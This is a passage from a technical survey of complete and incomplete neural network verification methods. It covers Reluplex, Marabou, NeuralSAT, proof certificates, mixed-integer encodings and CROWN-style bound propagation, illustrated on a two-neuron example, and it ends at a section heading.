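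Property 2 was false on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the violations were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The requirement was wrong, a possibility Russell and colleagues had warned about. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, because the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

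Property 7 covers the broadest region, including every bearing, every heading and every distance up to 60,760 feet. It is the only one of the ten properties on which Reluplex reached no verdict at all.

Proving robustness around a single input became much harder as the radius grew. Katz and colleagues tried five inputs and five radii on one network. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. They also tried to prove global robustness, which means no two nearby inputs anywhere in the input space produce very different outputs, but succeeded only on small networks. A verifier can test global robustness by searching two copies of the network at once, which doubles the number of ReLUs.

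### Planet, Marabou and NeuralSAT

Reluplex uses a contradiction to undo splits but doesn't record the conflict for later use. Modern SAT solvers record conflicts through conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a clause that forbids that combination everywhere in the search.

In the two-neuron example, suppose a verifier trying to refute y ≥ 0.6 splits on neuron 2 first. With neuron 2 on, it tries switching neuron 1 off and finds a contradiction. The simplest clause to record is "neuron 1 is on or neuron 2 is off", but this rules out nothing when the verifier moves on to the case where neuron 2 is off. The contradiction does not depend on neuron 2, because y = h₁ − 2h₂ cannot be positive when h₁ is 0. A verifier that detects this can record the stronger clause "neuron 1 is on" and never needs to try neuron 1 off again.

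*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced Planet, which uses a SAT solver to search over the neurons' states and learns clauses from contradictions. Planet solves additional linear programs to find which choices a contradiction depends on, and this takes time.

Planet also adds a linear relaxation of the whole network. If z lies between l and u, the point (z, h) must lie in the triangle between the graph of the ReLU and the straight line joining its two ends. In the example, z₁ lies between −1 and 1, so at x = ½ the triangle allows h₁ to be as high as 0.75, although its true value is 0.5. The relaxed network can then output 0.75, so the relaxation alone can't refute y ≥ 0.6. After a split on neuron 1, the relaxed maximum is 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other, so neither case can satisfy y ≥ 0.6, and the verifier doesn't have to decide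 the state of neuron 2.

Katz, Barrett and others released Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in 2019, and version 2.0 followed in 2024. Marabou still has its own simplex engine and splits neurons, but it also propagates bounds through the layers, supports activation functions other than ReLU and can divide a problem among several processor cores. It can also work on all the violated ReLU constraints together, by adding up how far each one is from being satisfied and trying to reduce the total to zero. If it has to split, its best existing rule picks the neuron with the largest estimated effect on this total.

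The choice of which neuron to split matters most near the start of the search, when a bad split can double the remaining work. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let Marabou try splits on ten candidate neurons, two levels deep, before it commits to one. A split scores higher if it settles many other neurons in both of its cases. A split that settles five neurons in each case scores 2.3, but a split that settles nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8.

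Marabou can also use these trials to fix some neurons without splitting them. If a neuron must be on in both cases of a trial split, Marabou can fix it as on. Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in Marabou and another verifier, α,β-CROWN, and it increased the number of solved problems by up to 57%.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer described NeuralSAT in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023). NeuralSAT combines clause learning with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds layer by layer and takes much less computation than running simplex on the whole network. The search sets neurons on or off, and bound propagation checks whether a counterexample is still possible under those settings. If not, NeuralSAT learns a clause. Ladner and colleagues report that NeuralSAT came fourth in the 2026 competition, which Marabou did not enter.

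The NeuralSAT project has also tried to verify networks in parts. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) presents CoVeNN, which computes assumptions that let it verify smaller subproblems, and refines those assumptions if they are not accurate enough. On seven networks and 140 properties, CoVeNN solved nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers.

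### Certificates for UNSAT verdicts

A bug in a verifier can cause a false UNSAT verdict, which is hard to detect. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each have about 20,000 lines of code, and the competitions have exposed several tools that reported false properties as proved. SAT solvers had the same problem, so their developers made them produce certificates that a small separate program, called a checker, can verify. As long as the checker is correct, it will reject a false proof caused by a bug in the verifier.

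In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced them. A certificate is a tree that records every split, and each branch ends with a short proof that its case is impossible. The proof is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. When the checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, the sum contradicts the variables' bounds. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever a linear case has no solution.

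For the two-neuron example, a certificate that y ≥ 0.6 is impossible can use these equations:

- A: z₁ − x = 0
- B: z₂ − x = −½
- C: y − h₁ + 2h₂ = 0
- D: h₁ − z₁ = 0, if neuron 1 is on
- E: h₂ − z₂ = 0, if neuron 2 is on

| Case | Combination | Result | Bounds that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 off | C | y − h₁ + 2h₂ = 0 | y ≥ 0.6, h₁ = 0, h₂ ≥ 0 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | A − B + C + D | y + 2h₂ − z₂ = ½ | y ≥ 0.6, h₂ = 0, z₂ ≤ 0 |
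| Both on | A − B + C + D − 2E | y + z₂ = ½ | y ≥ 0.6, z₂ ≥ 0 |

In every row, the bounds make the left side at least 0.6, while the right side is 0 or ½. The checker only has to do these sums and confirm that the cases cover every possibility, regardless of how Marabou found the multipliers.

Real proofs also use bounds that come from the ReLUs. For example, if h is at most 5, then z is at most 5. This doesn't follow from the linear equations, so the certificate records it as a lemma, along with the rule that justifies it. Marabou may tighten bounds many thousands of times in one search, and storing a proof of every step would take too much space, so Isac and colleagues keep one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and update them as the bounds change.

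Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 problems. The certificates for these problems had about 1.46 million final cases, or 13,000 per problem. The checker accepted every case in 97 of the 113 problems. It rejected 77 cases in the others, probably because of rounding errors. They then gave the rejected cases to an exact SMT solver, cvc5, which proved each one in under 20 seconds, so the UNSAT verdicts were correct despite the errors in some certificates. This suggests using a fast verifier for most of the search and an exact solver for the few cases where rounding causes trouble.

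Producing the certificates added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time, and checking them usually took considerably less time than solving the original problem. The full slowdown is larger, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off Marabou's bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. They left on the preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search begins. The certificates don't cover this step, so a bug there could still lead to a false verdict. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, notes that proof production also uses memory, since large proofs have to be stored during the search.

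*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes methods for shortening certificates by removing lemmas that the final contradictions don't depend on. The best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

The same analysis can speed up the search. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver. When Marabou refutes a case, PICID traces the proof backwards to find which splits it used and learns a clause from those alone. In the table above, the proof for "neuron 1 off" uses no fact about the state of neuron 2, so PICID could learn "neuron 1 is on" directly from the multipliers. Unlike Planet, PICID doesn't need to solve extra linear programs to find the clause, because it already has the proof.

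On four sets of networks with 64 to 1,024 neurons, PICID solved UNSAT problems 2.5 to 6 times faster on average than the version of Marabou that produces proofs. On ACAS Xu, with 90 minutes per problem, PICID proved 98 properties and Marabou proved 84. PICID proved 109 when it used 16 processor cores. The general-purpose solver cvc5, which can also produce proofs, solved none of these problems in two hours.

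PICID writes its certificates in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, so that independent checkers can read them. The checker Carcara finished checking 514 certificates from the single-core version. It fully confirmed 510, found gaps in three and rejected one. PICID deliberately leaves a gap when its own multipliers fail a sanity check. On one problem, PICID wrongly returned UNSAT although Marabou found a counterexample. The gaps in that certificate marked the cases where the error could have occurred.

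A certificate is only as trustworthy as its checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. Other researchers have written a checker in Imandra, a programming language that lets them prove the checker correct. According to Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, the Imandra checker can't yet handle some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

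Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, chose a much simpler certificate that many verifiers can produce. It contains the property and the list of cases, such as "neuron 1 off" and "neuron 1 on", but no multipliers. The checker rebuilds each case from the network file and uses Gurobi to confirm that it has no solution. The checker is only about 800 lines of Python, but it has to redo much of the arithmetic and relies on Gurobi, a large program that uses floating-point numbers, being correct.

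Their tests covered 400 true robustness properties on 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters. With 1,000 seconds for solving and checking together, NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 problems, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. Much of that gap reflects the speed of the verifiers. To compare the checkers alone, Duong and colleagues took 54 problems that Marabou had solved and ran both checkers on its proofs. The median times were similar, 3 seconds for the new checker and 4 for Marabou's, but the means were 9 and 204 seconds. (Their slides have the labels for mean and median the wrong way round, since times with a median of 204 seconds cannot have a mean of 4.)

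The verifier's strategy affects how hard its certificates are to check. NeuralSAT produced an average of 95 cases per problem, with about 600 neurons still undecided in each, while α,β-CROWN produced 230 cases with about 400 undecided. More cases mean more work in total, but each case is easier to check and the checker can process them in parallel. Across verifier settings, the checker confirmed 93.7% to 99.4% of the certificates within the time limit.

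*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* left residual networks, a common design for image classifiers in which some connections skip layers, out of its tests because the checker did not yet support them. It also left out the ACAS Xu networks, whose few inputs let verifiers solve the problems without splitting any neurons.

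## Mixed-integer programming encodings

Katz and colleagues had to write a new solver for ReLUs. Another family of verifiers translates the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. These verifiers can use existing general solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX, which companies have spent decades improving.

### One ReLU as four inequalities

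Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation value z, output h and bounds l and u. The encoding adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ uδ
- h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the neuron is on. The last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. When δ = 0, the neuron is off. The third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 forces h = 0, and since h ≥ z, z cannot be positive. In each case the other upper bound on h has no effect, because z always lies between l and u.

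A stable neuron needs no δ, because its output is always z or always 0. The rest of the network is already linear. For the two-neuron example, where z₁ lies in [−1, 1] and z₂ in [−1.5, 0.5], the inequalities are:

- h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ δ₁, h₁ ≤ x + 1 − δ₁
- h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x − ½, h₂ ≤ 0.5δ₂, h₂ ≤ x + 1 − 1.5δ₂

The solver maximises the output h₁ − 2h₂ for x between −1 and 1. The property holds if the maximum is at most 0.6.

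### Relaxing and branching

The solver first lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For a given z, the output h can then be as large as the smaller of uδ and z − l(1 − δ). The first expression rises with δ and the second falls, so h is largest where they are equal, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). This gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle. So relaxing δ gives exactly the triangle relaxation that Planet uses.

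For neuron 1, the line is h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, which gives the same maximum relaxed output as before, 0.75, at x = ½ and δ₁ = 0.75. Larger x doesn't increase this maximum, because h₂ must then be at least x − ½, and the output subtracts h₂ twice.

Since 0.75 is above 0.6, the solver branches on δ₁, the variable with a fractional value. This is the same split on neuron 1 that settled the problem for Planet's relaxation, so three linear programs are enough to prove the property. On larger problems, the solver keeps branching and drops each case whose relaxed maximum is low enough, until no cases remain or it finds an actual input that violates the property.

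### Why loose bounds are expensive

The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, however loose. People often call it the big-M encoding, because the simplest version replaces −l and u with one large constant M. If M is 10 in the example, the line for neuron 1 becomes h₁ ≤ (x + 10)/2, and the relaxed maximum rises from 0.75 to 5.25, more than ten times the true maximum.

In this small network, a split on neuron 1 still finishes the proof, because fixing δ₁ makes that neuron exact whatever its bounds were. In a large network, the relaxation stays loose at every neuron the solver has not yet fixed. With bounds of −M and M, the triangle allows an output as high as M/2 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. These errors can add up across a layer and grow in later ones, so the solver may have to fix most of the neurons before it can drop any case, which brings the search close to all 2ⁿ combinations.

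Loose bounds can also fail to show that a neuron is stable. On the smaller region [0.6, 1], both neurons are always on. Tight bounds show this, so the encoding can drop both binary variables, but with bounds of −10 and 10 it would have to keep them.

A large M also causes numerical problems. Solvers accept a δ that is close to a whole number, and Gurobi's default tolerance is 10⁻⁵. If M is 10,000, a neuron that should be off can output 0.1.

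### The first encodings

Several groups developed mixed-integer verifiers independently in 2017. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) used a single "sufficiently large" M for every neuron and solved the resulting program with Gurobi. They allowed a small total error in the equations between layers, usually 10⁻⁶, so that rounding errors would not make a reachable output look unreachable.

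The main example was a controller with three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. It balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and it must keep the cart on a track that ends 2.4 units from the centre. One property required the controller to clearly favour pushing right when the cart is at least 2 units left of centre and the pole is nearly upright. In under a second, Gurobi found a state in which the cart was already moving left and the controller pushed it left.

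The largest network that Lomuscio and Maganti tried, a classifier of news articles with 512 hidden ReLUs, took 40 seconds. They asked for an output that they already knew some input could produce, so the result was not a proof. They thought their encoding was much more efficient than the one Katz and colleagues had used in their comparison, where Gurobi timed out, but they could not test this because they did not have the same networks.

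A month earlier, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, had measured how much the choice of M matters. They compared three ways of choosing it on robustness problems for handwritten digits, with a limit of one hour per problem. The results for ten problems on a network with 200 hidden neurons were:

| Source of M | Problems decided |
|---|---|
| 10,000 for every neuron | 3 of 10 |
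| Interval arithmetic | 4 of 10 |
| Small mixed-integer programs over the preceding layers, plus branching on early layers first | 8 of 10 |

Interval arithmetic computes each neuron's range from the ranges of the neurons before it, as if those neurons could all reach their extremes together. The small mixed-integer programs account for more of the connections between neurons, but they take time to solve. On some easy problems with a smaller network, they increased the total time from 0.3 seconds to more than 15 seconds.

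Cheng and colleagues also computed "maximum resilience", a much stronger guarantee than robustness around one picture because it covers every input that the network assigns to a class with at least a chosen confidence. If the total change to any such input is smaller than the maximum resilience, that class stays among the two most likely. They could compute it only for small networks. For a simulated driving controller with 70 hidden neurons, one bound took about 37 minutes with the work divided 360 ways.

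Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, computed separate lower and upper bounds for each neuron, one layer at a time. For each neuron, they removed the other neurons in its layer and all later layers, then solved two mixed-integer programs to find the minimum and maximum of z. These bounds made the next layer's programs easier to solve. If a program ran out of time, they could still use the solver's current bound, which is valid even when it is not the tightest possible.

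They tested this by asking for the smallest change that would turn one digit into another chosen digit, such as a 0 into a 5. Solving each problem completely within 300 seconds became far more common:

| Hidden neurons | Solved with the solver's own bounds | Solved with tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 64% | 100% |
| 54 | 24% | 98% |
| 70 | 7% | 67% |

Solving the encoding of a network with fewer than 200 hidden neurons could still take an hour or more, partly because Fischetti and Jo put no limit on how far a pixel could change. Their bounds had to hold for every possible image, which made the bounds reusable but much looser than bounds for a small region around one image.

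### MIPVerify

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) combined these ideas in a tool called MIPVerify and added a better way to decide which bounds are worth more computation. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes MIPVerify as a direct extension of NSVerify, the tool based on Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding.

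MIPVerify computes bounds in stages, which Tjeng and colleagues call progressive bound tightening. It starts with interval arithmetic. If this shows that a neuron is stable, MIPVerify stops, because tighter bounds could not improve the encoding. If the neuron may still be unstable, MIPVerify solves a linear program for the upper bound, using the triangle relaxation of all the earlier layers. If the new upper bound is above 0, it solves another linear program for the lower bound. The neuron gets a binary variable only if it still appears unstable.

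MIPVerify similarly removes output labels that cannot have the top score anywhere in the region. For example, if the highest possible score for "3" is below the lowest possible score for "7", MIPVerify removes "3" from the problem.

To find out which features mattered most, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs:

| Version | Mean time per image (seconds) |
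|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.5 |
| Linear programs for every bound, without interval arithmetic first | 7.8 |
| Bounds computed for all possible pictures instead of the small region | 58 |
| One M per neuron instead of separate l and u | 4,598 |

The third row leaves out an initial hour spent computing the reusable bounds. The last row shows the effect of replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For example, bounds of −0.1 and 8 become −8 and 8, and the neuron's triangle then allows an output of up to 4 at z = 0, instead of about 0.1.

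On digit classifiers with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that alters the classification. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues' paper, so differences between the computers may account for a small part of the speedup.

The main experiments used the full test sets of MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each image had a time limit of 20 minutes. In the table, "certified" training minimises a provable bound on the network's worst-case error, while "adversarial" training uses images that an attack has altered. The "proved" column gives the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.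 "Broken" includes images that the network misclassifies without any change.

| Network and training | Radius | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Proved | Broken | Undecided | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 95.62% | 4.38% | 0 | 3.5 |
| Same design and training method | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 51.02% | 48.98% | 0 | 5.1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 92.79% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 136 |
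| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 97.26% | 2.73% | 0.01% | 46 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 69.19% | 14.36% | 16.45% | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 49.80% | 49.84% | 0.36% | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 22.40% | 77.29% | 0.31% | 15 |

Tjeng and colleagues tested eleven combinations of network and radius, and in nine of them MIPVerify decided at least 99.6% of the images. The residual network was far larger than any a complete verifier had handled before, but it misclassified 73% of the photographs even when they were unaltered.

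The smallest network in the table took the longest to verify. The two small convolutional MNIST networks at radius 0.1 have the same design, but the one with adversarial training has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and took almost 40 times as long. With certified training, the bounds alone settled more than 95% of the images, without branching. MIPVerify's success on large networks therefore depended heavily on how other researchers had trained them.

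These results also show how much an attack can underestimate a classifier's vulnerability. At radius 0.4, a strong gradient-based attack broke the classifier on 39.2% of the images, but adversarial examples existed for 49.0%. At radius 0.1, the two figures were much closer, at 4.1% and 4.4%.

Verification time also depends on the solver. On the first network, the mean time rose from 3.5 seconds with Gurobi to 19 seconds with Cbc and 36 seconds with GLPK, both of which are free solvers. With GLPK, almost 4% of the images timed out.

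### Stronger formulations

The triangle is the tightest possible relaxation of a ReLU if nothing is known except that z lies between l and u. But z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and their bounds contain more information. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show this with a neuron that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

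h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

Here l is −1.5 and u is 0.5. At the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, z is −0.5 and the triangle allows h to reach 0.25, although its true value is 0. The best linear relaxation gives exactly 0 there, because the corner isn't between any other points of the square. At (½, ½), z is also −0.5, but no linear relaxation can lower the limit of 0.25, because that point is halfway between (0, 0), where h is 0, and (1, 1), where h is 0.5.

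To get this relaxation, Anderson and colleagues write one upper limit on h for each subset of the inputs. Two inputs have four subsets:

- h ≤ 0.5δ
- h ≤ x₁ − 0.5δ
- h ≤ x₂ − 0.5δ
- h ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5δ

The first and last are the limits from the big-M encoding. Adding the first and third gives 2h ≤ x₂, so h must be 0 whenever x₂ is 0. In general, suppose that the inputs xᵢ lie between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, the weights wᵢ are positive and the bias is b. The limit for a subset I is then

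h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − δ)) + (b + Σ wᵢUᵢ)δ,

where the first sum covers the inputs in I and the second covers the others. For a negative weight, Lᵢ and Uᵢ change places. Anderson and colleagues prove that these limits, together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, give an exact formulation of a single neuron. Relaxing δ then adds nothing beyond what any linear relaxation of that neuron must allow.

A neuron with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ such limits, far too many to write down. So the solver starts with the big-M encoding and solves the relaxed problem. If the solution violates any of the missing limits, the solver adds the most violated one and solves again. To find that limit, it compares the term each input would contribute inside I with the term it would contribute outside, and picks the smaller. This takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

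Anderson and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs, using 100 images at radius 0.1 and a 30-minute timeout. The big-M encoding took 1,233 seconds on average and failed to finish on 79 of the 100 images, while adding the limits reduced the average to 174 seconds. On a second network, trained to keep its weights small, the limits reduced the average from 435 to 9 seconds, and every problem finished within two minutes. Another exact encoding gives each neuron its own copy of its inputs, but the extra variables made it about five times slower than the added limits on the first network.

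Combining exact formulations of single neurons does not give an exact formulation of the network. In the two-neuron example, each neuron has only one input, so its triangle is already exact and the new limits would change nothing. The relaxed maximum is still 0.75 because each neuron is relaxed separately.

### Mixed-integer solving in 2026

Mixed-integer programming is now mostly used as a component of larger verifiers. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses it on smaller networks, with tight values of l and u from bound propagation. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, can pass some of the subproblems left by its search to a mixed-integer solver, and vibecheck also includes one. Six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition list a Gurobi licence in their descriptions, two of them as optional, although NeuralSAT uses Gurobi only for linear programs.

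Researchers are still trying to extend the approach to more problems. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) returns to computing bounds with mixed-integer subproblems, as Fischetti and Jo did, and breaks up the problem to keep the subproblems manageable. Its stated aim is to bring mixed-integer verification "one step closer to viability". *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents BaVerLy, which builds on MIPVerify's encoding but checks the regions around several images together. It checks an image's region separately if the network appears not to be robust there.

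*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, February 2026) is a hybrid verifier that avoids binary variables in part of its search. It represents z as p − q, where p and q are nonnegative and their product is 0, so the neuron's output is p. Fischetti and Jo mentioned this option in 2017 but chose binary variables. The product constraint makes the problem nonlinear, so a standard solver may find a solution that is only locally optimal. But every solution corresponds to running the real network on a real input, so the worst case is at least as bad as that solution. If the solution breaks the property, it is a counterexample.

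E-Globe combines these solutions with guaranteed bounds from the other side, which it computes by bound propagation. It splits neurons until it decides the property or the solution's value and the bound are within a chosen tolerance of each other. It uses the on/off pattern of the solution it has found to choose which neuron to split next.

Li and colleagues tested E-Globe on networks with two hidden layers of 50 or 256 neurons. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, a mixed-integer solver slowed down sharply as the number of binary variables grew, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. Above about 120 binary variables, the mixed-integer solver was typically 100 times slower than E-Globe's nonlinear solver. The comparison favors E-Globe because the nonlinear solver on its own can find possible counterexamples but can't prove anything.

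Li and colleagues report that the full E-Globe tool ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than mixed-integer programming on one difficult image, with larger speed-ups at looser tolerances. They class E-Globe as formally incomplete because it can stop with a small gap between its bounds and no verdict.

Training probably explains why Li and colleagues saw a slowdown at 120 binary variables while MIPVerify could handle a network with an average of 1,906 unstable neurons. That network had been trained explicitly to tighten a relaxation much like the triangle, so most images needed no branching, while Li and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way.

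## Linear bound propagation

The tightest pre-activation bounds come from solving a linear or mixed-integer program for every neuron, which takes too long on a large network. Bound propagation is faster but gives looser bounds. It needs little more than the multiplications and additions that the network performs, and if the resulting bound on the output satisfies the property, the proof is complete. Albarghouthi describes the idea as executing the network on an infinite set of inputs at once.

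### Interval arithmetic

The simplest version computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by that input's upper bound and each negative weight by that input's lower bound, then adds the products. For the lower bound, it swaps the two input bounds. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with 0.

In the two-neuron example, z₁ lies in [−1, 1] and z₂ in [−1.5, 0.5], so h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 0.5]. Over these intervals, the output h₁ − 2h₂ is largest when h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, which gives f ≤ 1, although the true maximum is 0.5.

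No input produces this combination. The first neuron outputs 1 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same x. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that this problem occurs even without ReLUs, using two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which lies between 0 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 3.

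Interval arithmetic takes about twice as long as running the network, because it computes two numbers per neuron instead of one. But each layer adds error to the errors of the layers before it, so on a deep network with ordinary training the final bounds are usually too loose to prove anything.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of the dependence between neurons. The verifier writes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. If the expressions for two neurons both contain ε₁, changing ε₁ changes both values. Weighted sums cause no error, because the verifier applies the same weighted sum to the coefficients. Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable to cover the uncertainty about its output.

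A method called DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). In the example this slope is ½ for neuron 1 and ¼ for neuron 2. Starting from x = ε₁, the values are:

- h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂
- h₂ = 0.0625 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃
- f = h₁ − 2h₂ = 0.125 + 0.25ε₂ − 0.375ε₃

The shared variable ε₁ cancels out, and the output is at most 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.75.

General polyhedra, which allow any linear inequalities between the neurons, are even more precise. According to Yang and colleagues, the time and memory needed to propagate them through ReLUs can grow exponentially, which makes them impractical for large networks. Yang and colleagues instead record each neuron's exact formula as long as the neurons are stable, and introduce a new variable at each unstable one. Passing the resulting bounds to Reluplex improved its performance.

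### Two lines for each ReLU

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel. DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and others published in 2019, does the same. For an unstable neuron, the bounds are

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

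The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line, αz, never rises above the ReLU because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Stable neurons need no relaxation.

CROWN works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values h.
2. Replace each h that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each h that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The bound is now a linear function of that layer's z values.
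3. Replace each z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain, then find the largest value of the resulting linear function over the region.

The last step is easy when each input has its own range, because the maximum is at the upper end for inputs with positive coefficients and at the lower end for the others. The same steps with the two lines exchanged give a lower bound on the output.

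In the example, h₁ has a positive coefficient, so it becomes (x + 1)/2. The coefficient of h₂ is −2, so h₂ becomes α(x − ½). This gives

f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − ½) = ½ + α + (½ − 2α)x.

If α is below ¼, the right side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − α. If α is above ¼, it is largest at x = −1, where it equals 3α.

| α for neuron 2 | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| ¼ | 0.75 |
| ½ | 1.5 |
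| 1 | 3 |

All these bounds are valid, but the worst is four times the best. At α = ¼, x drops out of the formula and the bound is 0.75. DeepZ reached the same value because its slope for neuron 2 happens to be ¼.

### Choosing the slopes

CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method by Weng and colleagues that uses parallel lines, as DeepZ does. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average radius CROWN could prove was 0.00169, 26% larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00134, but CROWN took 17 seconds per image on one processor core, compared with 9 for Fast-Lin.

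CROWN can also handle smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords of the curve as the two bounding lines. Handling these functions took only about 20% longer than handling ReLUs.

In the two-neuron example, neuron 2 has u = 0.5 and l = −1.5, so CROWN's rule sets its α to 0. The resulting bound is 1, no better than interval arithmetic. The rule sets each neuron's slope using only that neuron's own bounds, but the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output.

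*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as parameters to optimise, a method now known as α-CROWN. It computes how the output bound changes with each α, moves each α a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, the bound is 1 − α while α is below ¼, so raising α tightens it. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.05, α-CROWN reaches ¼ after five steps.

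Gradient steps may not find the best slopes in a large network, but the bound is valid for any slopes between 0 and 1. The verifier can therefore stop optimising at any point, though poorly optimised slopes give a looser bound.

If l and u are fixed for every neuron, the best slopes give exactly the bound that a linear program would find with all the triangles, which is why the mixed-integer solver's first relaxation also gave 0.75. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than such a linear program. The bounds l and u of a neuron in the third layer depend on the slopes chosen in the first two, so changing those slopes can also shrink the triangles in later layers. In a linear program the triangles must stay fixed, because the problem would no longer be linear if they could change.

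Xu and colleagues plotted these bounds for one problem. CROWN's rule first gave a much looser bound than the linear program's, but optimising the slopes soon made it tighter than the linear program's. They then built a new linear program from the optimised l and u, which improved the bound only slightly. They say that α-CROWN can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

### Graphics processors and general networks

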